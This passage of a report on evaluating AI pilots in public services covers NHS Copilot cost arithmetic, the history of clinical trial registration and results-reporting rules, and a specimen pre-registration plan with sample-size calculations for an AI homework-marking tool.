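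Markson quotes no government reply to the briefing. Parker welcomes the government's plans for new research methods and an AI Economics Institute, and reports that existing evidence shows both gains and losses. The briefing is therefore a case for better estimates and does not prove that AI saves no time.

### When an imperfect figure is good enough

A public service can reasonably buy a tool before it knows how much time the tool saves, because staff go without any benefit the tool does bring while the service waits. The Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) describes a "test-and-learn" approach, in which departments try a range of AI projects and learn quickly from real use. Digital Health reported that some senior NHS digital leaders have gone further and called for an end to repeated pilots.

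A low price strengthens their case. Constantin valued the NHS contract at roughly £120 million, or about £240 per person, without giving its length. If it covers one year and an hour of staff time is worth £20, a licence pays for itself when its user puts 12 extra hours a year, or about 3 minutes per working day, to good use. The choice between 12 and 43 minutes then matters less than whether people use at least 3 of those minutes well. NHS England's estimate of 3,600 roles also comes to about 3 minutes a day per licence holder, so the deal might roughly break even on patient care alone. These calculations leave out the cost of training people, checking Copilot's output and correcting the mistakes they miss.

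The argument also depends on being able to stop using the tool. A hospital can easily let a few hundred licences lapse after a year, but withdrawing a tool from half a million people is much harder, especially once trusts have built their own software agents on it. Microsoft (2026) presents building these agents as part of the deal. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee named Microsoft among the few large suppliers on which the public sector already depends. The 43-minute figure was probably good enough to justify a larger trial, but it was weak support for a purchase of this size.

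NHS England could have measured Copilot's effect while rolling it out by drawing lots for which trusts got it first, as the Wisconsin team did for clinicians with AI scribes. Constantin reported a plan to give Copilot to 200,000 people in the first six months and the rest within a year, while NHS England expected to finish by October 2026. On either timetable, some trusts would have had to wait anyway. NHS England could then have compared trusts with and without Copilot on outcomes such as how quickly patients received their clinic letters.

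## What the reforms of clinical trial reporting changed

Medicine had trouble with missing and over-favourable results long before AI pilots began. Since about 2000, journals and governments have pressed researchers to register their trials, by entering the design and planned outcomes in a public database, and to post the results there afterwards. Some of these reforms changed what researchers did, but others had little effect because nobody checked or punished those who ignored them.

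### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Researchers need a complete record of trials to measure how misleading the published record is. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds one for new drugs. A company seeking approval must send the FDA its plan for each trial in advance and the results afterwards, so it can't easily hide a failed trial or change the primary outcome.

Erick Turner and colleagues used these files in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008). They took all 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, and looked for matching journal articles:

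| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as if positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 40 | 11 | 23 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) looked positive. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive.

Unpublished trials account for about half of that gap. If the 51 published trials had all been reported accurately, 37 of them (73%) would have been positive. Leaving trials unpublished raised the apparent success rate from 51% to 73%, and misleading articles raised it from 73% to 94%. A list of all trials would reveal the unpublished ones, but detecting a misleading article also requires a record of what the researchers had planned to measure.

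The drugs' average benefit over a placebo was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals. The journals therefore exaggerated the benefit by 32% overall, and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs. The drugs did beat placebo on average in the FDA's data, so doctors were wrong mainly about the size of the benefit. Turner's team could not tell whether the sponsors had never submitted the unpublished trials or the journals had rejected them.

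### Registration as a condition of publication

In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes editors of leading journals, announced that its members would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it in advance. According to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*, to meet this condition from 2005, researchers had to register a trial before enrolling the first participant.

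The rule works because companies must register a trial at its start, before anyone knows whether the result will be good. A company that wants to be able to publish a success therefore has to register the eventual failures too. In a follow-up to the 2008 study, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) report that registrations rose by 73% within five months in 2005.

But the rule works only if editors refuse trials that were registered late, and many have not. Turner and colleagues note that journals that officially support the policy still publish many trials that were registered late or not at all. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017, around a decade after the rule began, and found that researchers had registered only 64% in advance. Most of these trials ran at a single centre, and half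 had 50 participants or fewer, so they are closer in scale to a typical AI pilot than large drug trials are. The UCLA trial of AI scribes would also have broken the rule, because its team submitted it for registration five weeks after it started.

#### Heart trials before and after 2000

Registration appears to have sharply reduced the share of large heart trials that found a benefit. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

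Freedom to choose the main outcome could explain most of the difference. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If their teams had been free to present that measure as the main result, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have announced a success, almost the same share as before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that other things changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left new treatments less room to help, and the institute became directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials. Tougher comparisons are a less likely cause of the drop in the success rate, since about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods. Unpublished failures can't explain the drop. The search found ten unpublished trials, and even if all ten were failures from before 2000, the success rate for that period would still have been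 17 out of 40, or 43%.

The share of trials showing a benefit also fell among those whose primary outcome was an event such as a death, stroke or heart attack, from 7 of 14 early trials to 1 of 21 later ones, by a rough count from the list of trials. The overall fall therefore isn't explained by the early trials' greater reliance on indirect measures, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can often shift more easily than it can prevent deaths.

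The dates are a stronger reason to doubt that registration caused the change. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had funding before 2000, when the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Their teams registered before publishing, but most had probably begun the trial before they registered, so the registered outcome may not have been the original one. Closer supervision by the institute may have done as much as registration to hold researchers to a plan. Registration probably contributed to the fall from 57% to 8%, but nobody can say how much.

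### Outcomes that changed after registration

A registered plan restrains researchers only if someone compares it with the published article. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, did this for the trials in five leading journals, all of which had endorsed CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials. They judged that researchers had misreported outcomes in 58 trials. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* gives the full count across 67 trials, in which researchers left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so, or about five of each per trial.

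These totals include secondary outcomes, and dropping a minor measure is much less serious than replacing the primary one. Still, the editors had publicly committed to correct reporting and could have looked up the plans. The COMPare team sent the journals a correction letter about every misreported trial and tracked how editors and researchers responded. Most readers would never do this much work, so most changes will go unnoticed if journals leave the checking to readers.

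Researchers can obscure a failed trial even when they publish its results, as the case of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine shows. The FDA judged two of the drug's trials, both registered, to be negative. They appeared in journals only as a single pooled analysis, which replaced the primary method of handling patients who dropped out with a different one, and this produced a statistically significant benefit. The abstract reported that result, while the separate, non-significant results did not appear until the fifth page of the results section. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the primary method, they found an effect of 0.10 SD, with a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.28.

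*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* covers a larger set of 105 depression trials, including the original 74. The FDA considered 52 of them negative or questionable, and 25 of those were published in a journal. Ten of the 25 appeared positive in print because the researchers left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the primary outcome for a secondary one. Another five were reported as negative, but their abstracts concluded that the treatment was effective. That leaves at most ten of the 52 with an article that plainly reported the failure.

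### The American duty to post results

In 2007 the US Congress went further than the journals by requiring sponsors to report results, under section 801 of the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. According to the law firm King & Spalding, detailed rules followed in September 2016 and took effect in January 2017. Sponsors of most drug and device trials with a connection to the United States must now post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the trial's completion. The law exempts the earliest-stage drug trials and small feasibility studies of devices.

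Sponsors can no longer excuse an unreported trial by saying that no journal would publish dull or disappointing results, because registries accept results whatever they show. Posting results in a registry also makes the figures available without an author's interpretation.

CenterWatch's *FDA Finalizes Enforcement Procedure for ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* gives the maximum penalty as $10,000 per violation, with potentially another $10,000 for each day until the sponsor corrects it. A sponsor who ignored the FDA for a year could owe more than $3.6 million.

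The FDA (2026) found that 29.6% of trials that were very likely covered by the law and past the deadline had no results on the registry. The other 70% or so include trials that reported late, so the share that met the deadline must be lower.

Where no law applied, compliance was much worse. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020 about 90% of the universities' trials, 1,468 in all, were past a similar deadline with no results on the American registry. The US law covered only four of them. The number of violations was probably higher, because a federal court had ruled in February 2020 that the law also applied to trials from 2007 to 2017, but most of the missing results were still not violations.

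The difference between 30% and 90% suggests that a legal duty matters, though its effect is smaller than the full difference. The figures are more than five years apart. Drug companies may have staff to file results, while a university researcher may have moved to another project. Some of the university results were probably in journals. Among the California trials, 46% had results in the registry but 69% had a journal article.

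The California figures also show that results come out slowly. Researchers had reported 58% of the results in some form within two years of a trial's end and 81% within five years, but five years is far too long for someone choosing software to wait.

#### AllTrials and the public tracker

The law let campaigners measure compliance. In *How to Get All Trials Reported*, Goldacre (2015) welcomed a World Health Organization statement calling for the methods and results of all trials to be made available, but argued that it would need regular audits and individual accountability to have an effect.

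AllTrials, a campaign for the reporting of every trial, then backed a website that does such an audit. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, from the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, lists trials whose results are overdue under the US law, with the sponsor's name and how many days late they are. It also ranks sponsors and totals the fines the government could have imposed. The institute says it built the tracker because the FDA was not publicly tracking compliance.

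A tracker like this takes little work to run because the registry already lists each trial's completion date and the law sets the deadline. Nobody has to read the results or judge the quality of the trial. For the same reason, the tracker cannot detect when a sponsor posts results on time but publishes a misleading article about them.

### Antidepressant trials after the reforms

Turner and colleagues repeated their comparison for four newer antidepressants, which the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. These had 30 trials with 13,747 patients, and the FDA again considered half of them positive. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals as positive. Of the 15 negative ones, seven (47%) appeared as negative, compared with 11% for the older drugs. (The follow-up counts 4 of 37 older negative trials as openly reported, one more of each than in 2008.)

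The exaggeration of the drugs' benefit fell from 0.10 SD to 0.05 SD, or from 32% to about 21%. The exaggeration disappeared when the team included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. But those doses had done well in trials, so this comparison leaves out much of the evidence that sponsors had a reason to hide.

The 15 negative trials divide sharply according to whether the study lists a registry number for them:

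| | Published as negative | Published as positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry number (8 trials) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| No registry number (7 trials) | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Every negative trial with a registry number reached a journal in some form, while all but one of the negative trials without a number stayed unpublished. Registration may have made negative trials harder to leave unpublished. But the unregistered trials may have been older, or companies may have registered the trials they already meant to publish, and 15 trials of four drugs are too few to tell which explanation is right. The two misleadingly published trials in the table were both of desvenlafaxine, and registration did not stop their sponsor from presenting them as a success.

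Drug companies faced pressures other than the reforms in these years. Antidepressants attracted lawsuits and much critical research, including the 2008 study, and Turner and colleagues think reporting might have improved substantially without any new rules. They also note that selective reporting had once carried little risk of detection, and that researchers' attitudes have changed.

### Britain's rules from April 2026

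For years before the law required it, British regulators expected sponsors to register trials and report results. The Health Research Authority (HRA), which oversees research ethics committees, published figures on compliance in *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published* (2026). Sponsors of 94% of the trials that got ethical approval in 2024 said they had registered them or were doing so. But sponsors of only 32% of trials that ended in 2023 said they had published results on a registry. Sponsors of another 44% said they hadn't, and the HRA received no final report for the remaining 24%.

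Timing probably explains why research teams register trials much more reliably than they report results. At the start of a trial, the team needs approval and has staff to fill in forms. A year after the trial ends, the funding has run out and the team no longer needs the regulator's approval.

*The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* came into force on 28 April 2026. Sponsors must now register a medicines trial before recruiting anyone or within 90 days of approval, whichever is earlier. They must publish a summary of the results in the same registry within 12 months of the trial's end, and offer participants a plain-language version. Sponsors of trials that were already recruiting had to register them by 27 July 2026, under the transitional arrangements in the HRA's *Clinical trials regulations*.

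A sponsor can ask for a delay, for instance to protect commercial secrets. Each delay can last up to 30 months, and the total can reach ten years. A ten-year delay may be tolerable for a drug with a long patent, but it would make a result about an AI tool worthless to buyers. The regulations allow a complete waiver only in exceptional circumstances, such as national security.

Failing to register a trial or publish a summary is now an offence, as the HRA's *Research transparency requirements for clinical trials* explains. The medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), describes prosecution as a last resort in its *Clinical Trials Regulations enforcement provisions*. It will normally seek compliance before issuing a formal infringement notice.

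A less dramatic clause, which may matter more, allows the MHRA to consider a sponsor's unregistered trials and unpublished results when the sponsor applies to run a new trial. The MHRA's *Clinical trials for medicines* repeats this warning in its guidance on ending a trial. If the MHRA uses this power, a company planning a dozen trials has a strong reason to register its earlier trials and publish their results, but the clause gives no such reason to a small sponsor that never plans another trial.

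It's too early to know whether the rules work. Results from a trial that ended on the day the rules came into force are not due until April 2027.

### Trials of AI in medicine

The new British duties apply only to trials of medicines, so a trial of an AI scribe falls outside them. The HRA's guidance for other clinical trials, *Research transparency requirements for non-CTIMP clinical trials*, sets the same deadline for registration, but the new offences don't apply to breaches of it. The American law covers devices as well as drugs, including some diagnostic software, but only if the FDA regulates the product.

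Researchers who test medical AI have their own reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a protocol or article should contain. SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, both from 2020, extend older checklists for trial protocols and trial reports, respectively. Under both, researchers should state which version of the AI system they are testing, what data it needs, how they handle poor or missing data, what skills its users need, and how its output feeds into decisions. Under CONSORT-AI, they should also analyze the system's errors or explain why they did not.

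The 2022 DECIDE-AI guideline covers small early studies in which an AI system first advises clinicians on real patients. It focuses more on how people use the system, what goes wrong and how the developers change the software during the study. Many AI pilots in hospitals are closer to this kind of study than to a full trial. A hospital that wants to learn how staff use a tool would get more from the guideline's checklist than from a weak estimate of minutes saved.

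These items address gaps. For example, the Wisconsin researchers couldn't control updates to their AI scribe during the trial, so a buyer needs to know which versions the clinicians used.

None of the three checklists can make a hospital publish its results. If a hospital pilots an AI scribe, finds no benefit and moves on without writing an article, there is nothing for a checklist to apply to. Even when there is an article, researchers fill in the CONSORT-AI checklist after they know the results. SPIRIT-AI applies earlier, to the protocol, but it helps outsiders only if the researchers make the protocol public.

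Missing trials also make it hard to interpret counts of successes in medical AI. If most published trials favour AI tools, the tools may be good, or trials with unfavourable results may be unpublished. For antidepressants, researchers could settle this question using the FDA's files. Many AI tools reach hospitals without an approval process like the one for a new drug, so there are often no equivalent files to check.

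Testing several products in one trial offers some protection against selective reporting. The UCLA paper reported DAX Copilot's disappointing result alongside Nabla's better one. If each company had run its own trial, DAX's maker could have withheld its result. In the joint trial, leaving out either product would have meant hiding a third of the participants.

### Why some rules had more effect than others

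Every trial first needed an ethics committee's approval, which gave the HRA a complete list, so it knows that 24% of trials are missing a final report. The FDA's files provided a complete list of antidepressant trials, but no such list exists for government AI pilots. A voluntary registry is weaker because anyone who relies on it cannot see the trials that researchers never enter.

A fixed deadline lets anyone check whether results are overdue, rather than complain vaguely about secrecy. Under the 12-month rule for medicines trials, the Redbox evaluation would have been six months overdue when it came out.

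Reminders seem to help even without penalties. After the HRA's staff chased sponsors for final reports on trials that ended in 2023, the response rate rose from 68% to 76%. The HRA now plans to publish a list of sponsors who haven't reported results or haven't said whether they did. In the United States, the FDA sent reminders on 30 March 2026 to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for a total of more than 3,000 trials, some of them publicly funded.

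The large fines the law allows have probably done little to improve reporting. According to its *ClinicalTrials.gov* page about enforcement, the FDA first sends a private warning called a pre-notice. If the sponsor does nothing, the FDA can issue a formal notice of noncompliance, and then a fine. The FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, as of April 2026. At that rate of about 18 pre-notices a year, the FDA would need more than 160 years to send one about each trial covered by its March reminders, although some of those sponsors had submitted results that were still going through quality checks.

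The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) found that the FDA's formal notices had been highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. At the time, the FDA had issued only five and, UAEM reported, had never fined anyone. After UAEM petitioned for more enforcement, the FDA agreed to make its pre-notices public but refused to commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. The FDA has continued to send letters since, including two in October 2026 to the companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

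A sponsor that receives a formal notice may comply because the fine has become a real possibility, or because the FDA posts the notice where investors and competitors can read it. Either way, the sponsor has to believe that someone has noticed its particular trial. A general duty to report, even with a penalty of $10,000 a day, does not create that belief if thousands of other sponsors ignore it without consequence.

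The FDA's power to refuse approval has been the most effective sanction in this history, though it involves no fine. Drug companies give the FDA the results of their failed trials, including unpublished ones, because they can't sell the drug in the United States without its approval. The journals' rule and the MHRA's new power over future applications work in a similar way, by withholding something the sponsor wants, but they are weaker because editors make exceptions and the MHRA may choose not to act. A public body deciding whether to buy an AI tool has the same kind of leverage over the vendor, but only until it signs the contract.

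## Registering an AI pilot before it starts

A public body can't use its leverage over a vendor unless it knows what result would justify the purchase. Officials who decide this after the pilot can usually find a figure that supports buying, because a pilot produces so many figures. Pre-registration requires them to decide before the pilot starts and to publish a dated record of the study's design, the outcomes it will measure and the planned analysis.

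### A specimen for a homework-marking tool

The education ministry in the invented lesson-planner pilot also had a marking tool on hand. Suppose this tool drafts marks and comments on maths homework for teachers to check, and the ministry hopes that fuller feedback will help pupils learn. Its registration might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to buy a three-year licence for Year 8 maths in all state secondary schools. Buy at the quoted price if the estimated effect is at least 0.20 SD. If it is smaller but statistically significant, buy only at a lower price. Otherwise, do not buy. |
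| Users and sites | Year 8 maths teachers in 52 schools, drawn by lot from those willing to take part. |
| Comparison | After the September 2027 test, lots decide which 26 schools get the tool. The other 26 mark as usual until the ministry publishes the results. |
| Primary outcome | Score on a standardised maths test in June 2028. An outside company marks it without knowing which schools had the tool. |
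| Smallest effect worth paying for | 0.20 SD. |
| Sample size | 50 randomly chosen pupils per school, 2,600 in total. |
| Analysis | Compare pupils by the group their school was drawn into, whether or not teachers used the tool. Adjust for September scores and for grouping within schools. If the share of pupils missing the June test differs by more than 5 percentage points between groups, also report best-case and worst-case estimates. |
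| Harms | Each month, outside teachers re-mark 500 pieces of homework from each group without knowing which group they came from. Report the share of wrong marks, with separate figures for pupils still learning English. |
| Stopping rule | Suspend the tool if the share of wrong marks is 5 percentage points higher than in the comparison schools, or if pupils' data leak. Do not stop early because results look good. |
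| Publication | Full report by 30 November 2028, whatever the result. No national contract before then. |

If the ministry mainly wanted to save teachers' time, marking time should be the primary outcome, and pupils' scores would become a check for harm. The ministry could base the 0.20 SD figure on what the same money would achieve if schools spent it on something else, such as tutoring.

In a trial of this size, an estimate above roughly 0.14 SD would be statistically significant, so the ministry would ask for a discount if the estimate fell between 0.14 and 0.20 SD. A tool with a true effect of 0.20 SD would miss the 0.20 SD threshold for full price about half the time. That mistake would do little harm, because a tool with that effect is worth about what the ministry would pay for it. A tool with a true effect of 0.30 SD would meet the threshold about nine times in ten.

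The rule about missing pupils is meant to prevent analysts from choosing how to handle drop-outs after seeing how each method changes the result. Outsiders could not rule out that this happened in the Sierra Leone trial of Gemini. Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink (2026), in *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research*, recommend writing "what if" rules into the plan, so that analysts can respond to problems in the data without picking whichever method gives the most flattering result. Their guidance is an annex to the Magenta Book, the British government's manual on evaluation.

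The ban on stopping early for good news matters most in pilots that collect results continuously, such as from software logs. An analyst who tests the results after each fifth of the data arrives and stops at the first significant result raises the risk of a false positive from 5% to about 14%.

### Allowing for pupils grouped in schools

If the ministry could draw lots for each pupil separately, the number it needed would be:

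pupils = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (smallest effect)² = 31.36 ÷ 0.20² = 784

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the true effect is 0.20 SD.

But because pupils at the same school tend to have similar scores, 50 of them provide less information than 50 unrelated pupils. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow to make up for this:

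design effect = 1 + (pupils per school − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the intra-school correlation, the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. The specimen assumes ρ is 0.10, but a real ministry should calculate it from its own test records. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.10 = 5.9, so the trial needs 784 × 5.9 = 4,626 pupils.

The September test brings the number down again. If September scores explain half of the variation in June scores, both within and between schools, the trial needs half as many pupils, 2,313, or about 46 schools. The ministry recruits 52 in case some drop out. Each of these assumptions affects the number of schools, shown here before any allowance for drop-out and rounded up to give two equal groups:

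| Assumption | Schools needed |
|---|---|
| As in the specimen | 48 |
| Test 100 pupils per school instead of 50 | 44 |
| ρ is 0.15 instead of 0.10 | 66 |
| No September test | 94 |
| Smallest effect is 0.10 SD instead of 0.20 | 186 |

Testing twice as many pupils in each school reduces the number of schools needed by only four, whereas the baseline test reduces it by 46. The registration also has to commit the analyst to accounting for the grouping of pupils within schools. With a design effect of 5.9, an analyst who ignored this grouping would find a "significant" effect, good or bad, in about 42% of trials of a tool that did nothing.

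### Model versions and updates

A product name isn't enough to identify an AI tool, because the vendor can change the underlying model overnight. The registry entry for the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) trial of AI scribes, UCLA Health (2025), names Nabla and mentions models "like Azure OpenAI's GPT-4", but gives no version. It identifies the other product only as "Vendor B". The entry's reference list includes SPIRIT-AI, the guideline under which researchers should state the version.

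For the marking tool, the ministry would register the product release, the exact model version and the prompt, meaning the standing instructions sent to the model with each piece of homework. It would also register the mark scheme, any setting that affects how much the output varies, and whether a teacher must approve every mark. If the vendor regards its prompt as a trade secret, it could give the text to the evaluator in confidence and publish a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters a single character.

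The contract should oblige the vendor to keep that version running for the whole trial, apart from security fixes. Sometimes this will be impossible, because the vendor rents the model from another company that is about to retire it. The registration therefore needs a rule for changes, such as this one:

- The vendor gives 30 days' notice and records the date, the old and new versions and the reason in a public log.
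- Before the switch, the evaluator runs 1,000 stored pieces of homework, which a panel of teachers has already marked, through both versions.
- If the new version agrees with the panel less often by more than 3 percentage points, schools stop using the tool until the vendor fixes it.
- The primary analysis still covers every school and the whole period.

The evaluator could also rerun the stored homework every month to catch changes that the vendor didn't announce.

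If a trial has a randomised comparison group, the comparison stays fair when the tool is updated partway through, but the estimate then describes a mixture of two versions. A buyer who signs for three years will get a series of versions anyway, so an estimate for the tool with its updates may be more useful than one for a frozen model. The log lets the buyer judge how much the product has changed since the trial.

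### What British government rules require

The Treasury's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* covers design well. It sets out three things evaluators can randomise: who gets access, when they get it, or who receives encouragement and training. Evaluators should specify which model a service used and how the service used it.

One of its invented examples is a tool that, much like Redbox, summarises documents for civil servants who brief ministers. Unlike in the plan for the real Redbox trial, the evaluators choose at random who gets early access, and an independent expert scores a sample of briefings without knowing which ones involved the tool. Staff with the tool take 3 hours 15 minutes per briefing, compared with 4 hours 55 minutes for staff without it, and quality is about the same.

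The guidance is weaker on committing to a plan in advance. Only one of its four invented examples includes a pre-analysis plan, and its main principles do not include public registration.

UK central government departments have a light duty to register their evaluations, including pilot studies. Since April 2024, they have had to use the Evaluation Registry, a website listing the government's planned, current and finished evaluations, according to the UK Civil Service's *Public launch of the Evaluation Registry* (2025). The duty covers ministerial departments, the tax authority HMRC and the UK Statistics Authority. The Evaluation Task Force's *Guidance on using the Evaluation Registry* exempts other public bodies unless the evaluation concerns one of the government's major projects. Most AI pilots in hospitals, schools and councils therefore don't have to be registered.

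To register a planned evaluation, a department only has to give a title, the type of evaluation, a general description and an expected publication date. Registration makes it harder to bury a report, but a department that gives only these details can still change which outcomes it reports without anyone noticing. It can also change the publication date at any time, according to the Evaluation Task Force's *Evaluation Registry FAQs*. Unless the site keeps the earlier dates visible, a late report can appear to be on time.

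The exemptions are also broad. Departments don't have to register a plan if freedom of information law would let them withhold it, on grounds such as commercial interests or the formulation of policy. The registry also leaves out pilots that departments don't evaluate, because it lists only evaluations.

When a department fails to register, the Task Force contacts it and can then refer the case to the Office for Statistics Regulation and to the Treasury teams that oversee the department's spending. The regulator's *Welcoming the new Evaluation Registry* (2025) also promises to take up delays in publishing evaluations. Referral to the Treasury teams could be the stronger sanction, since they control money that departments want.

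In May 2026, the UK government updated the Magenta Book to include an expectation of "proportionate preregistration" (*Summary of Magenta Book Updates*, 2026). Blumenau and colleagues say a department can record its plans in advance by storing a dated copy internally, sending one to the Task Force or publishing it. They say publication may be disproportionate because plans change, small evaluations can't justify the paperwork, and some details are sensitive.

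The chance that a plan will change is a weak reason not to register it, because a registered plan can have dated amendments. The team evaluating an employment support service for people with health conditions published its protocol before the service began, then changed the design several times and explained each change. Sensitive content is a better reason to withhold part of a plan than to withhold all of it.

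The Task Force tells departments to judge a pilot's importance by the full cost of rolling out the policy, so a cheap trial of an office assistant meant for half a million staff is a high-stakes evaluation. Sending the plan to the Task Force would prove its date to someone outside the department, but readers couldn't compare the report with the plan unless it was also published.

A department, council or school can use a public registry. Blumenau and colleagues list the Open Science Framework and the Social Science Registry. The Australian Centre for Evaluation's *Preregistration and pre-analysis plans* adds the Registry of Efficacy and Effectiveness Studies, which is free. Registering a pilot in a public registry usually involves giving its primary outcomes, design and sample size, details that a minimal entry in the British government's registry lacks.

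The Evaluation Task Force plans to expand its registry and to establish frameworks for evaluating AI tools by 2029. Adding fields for the primary outcome and the model version to the registry would be an easy first step.

### Pilots that do not count as research

Research rules generally depend on a study's purpose. A hospital that tests software to run its own clinics better can class the work as operations, even if it randomises staff. In its registry entry, the UCLA team wrote that "this initiative is not being done for research purposes". Its stated aims were to improve quality, efficiency and business operations, and to inform a roll-out across the health system expected in spring 2025.

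Hospitals can have a legitimate reason for using the label, since they change their procedures constantly and could not take every change through a research ethics committee. But a pilot that skips the committee is also left off the list of studies that such approvals create.

The UCLA team registered anyway, because it planned to publish. A hospital that doesn't plan to publish lacks that reason to register. The public could not see the entry until 27 January 2025, twelve days after the trial ended, but the team had submitted it about five days into the trial's second month. The primary outcome was writing time in that month, so the team could have seen little of the primary outcome data when it submitted the entry, though it could already have looked at the first month's data.

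A public body could tie registration to the purchase, which would avoid arguments over what counts as research. Its finance team could refuse to consider a business case that relies on a pilot's results unless the pilot has a dated public plan.

### Registered reports

Some journals use a stricter form of registration called the registered report. Reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data. If the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the results whatever they are, provided the researchers follow the plan. *Practical routes to preregistration* traces the format to the journal *Cortex* in 2013 and reports that more than 300 journals have adopted it.

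*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some of this gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas or to repeat findings they doubt.

*Registered reports* offers a cleaner comparison because it covers experiments on supposed psychic abilities, where most scientists would expect no real effects. In ordinary papers, 28.4% of the statistical tests were significant, compared with 8.4% in registered reports, which is close to the roughly 5% that chance alone would produce.

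Pre-registration seems to help less without a journal's promise to publish. *Preregistration in practice* summarises two comparisons in psychology in which pre-registered studies had a lower share of positive results than other studies (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%). Both comparisons counted some registered reports as pre-registered studies, which probably made the gaps larger.

Before the first user logs on, a government could copy the format by having outside reviewers approve the plan and by agreeing to publish the results. Psychology experiments are very different from software pilots, so there is little reason to expect the success rate of AI pilots to halve. But both fields face similar pressure not to report null results.

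### Departures from registered plans

Researchers often depart from the plans they register. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 70 checks of more than 6,000 studies, nearly all of them clinical. Between 29% and 37% of the studies had a primary outcome that differed from the plan in some way, such as its timing. For secondary outcomes, the range was 50% to 75%. Many of the checks didn't record whether the researchers had disclosed the change, so these figures overstate how often researchers changed outcomes without saying so.

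*Comparing dream to reality* examined 27 pre-registered psychology studies. All but two departed from their plans, and only one disclosed every departure. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers, 28% of its sample, kept to their plans or disclosed every change.

Departing from the plan can be the right decision, because following a plan with a mistake in it makes the study worse. A departure is a problem when readers don't know about it. Blumenau and colleagues recommend that evaluators describe each change and also report the analysis closest to the original plan, even if it isn't the main result.

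Even people who are given the plan may not catch departures from it. In one trial, sending peer reviewers information about each study's registration made no detectable difference to the number of discrepancies between the studies and their registrations. A ministry could assign a specific person to compare the pilot's report with its plan, and publish the comparison alongside the report.

### Fast-changing tools and small pilots

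Developers may object that a registered trial will describe a model that no longer exists by the time the results come out, which is a good argument for short trials. The UCLA trial took about two months, and the Treasury's guidance notes that some randomised trials take only a few months. Writing the plan adds little time, since a competent team has to choose its outcome and sample anyway. If a product changes too much each month for any trial to describe it, a three-year contract for it is also risky.

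A school that tries the marking tool with four teachers can't do power calculations or pay for outside tests, and shouldn't have to. A one-page entry would be enough, giving the tool's version, any comparison, the main outcome and a publication date. The school can learn from such a pilot whether the tool suits its teachers, but even careful registration wouldn't make the pilot adequate support for a national purchase, because the specimen needs about 48 schools to detect even a fairly large effect. Twenty schools that registered the same outcome and measured it in the same way could combine their results, which is much harder if each chooses its own measure afterwards.

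### Exploring first

The strongest case against early registration comes from the British government's AI Exemplars, a set of projects meant to explore where AI could help public services. In its June 2026 report on the programme, the Government Digital Service said that teams kept running into similar obstacles, including procurement rules and unready data. Several departments were duplicating each other's work. A fixed plan with one primary outcome would have been a poor way to discover these problems, and a randomised trial of a tool that can't yet access the data it needs would waste time.

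The programme's results are less useful for deciding what to buy. The account mentions that AI tools in the probation service have summarised more than 150,000 meetings, but this figure measures use, not accuracy or the time officers saved. It lists the difficulty of "evidencing value early on" among the obstacles to expansion. The government is now moving to fewer, larger projects, including a national AI tutoring programme, and describes the Exemplars as "stepping stones" towards this phase. The account doesn't describe any registered test between the small projects and the national ones, though departments may have planned one.

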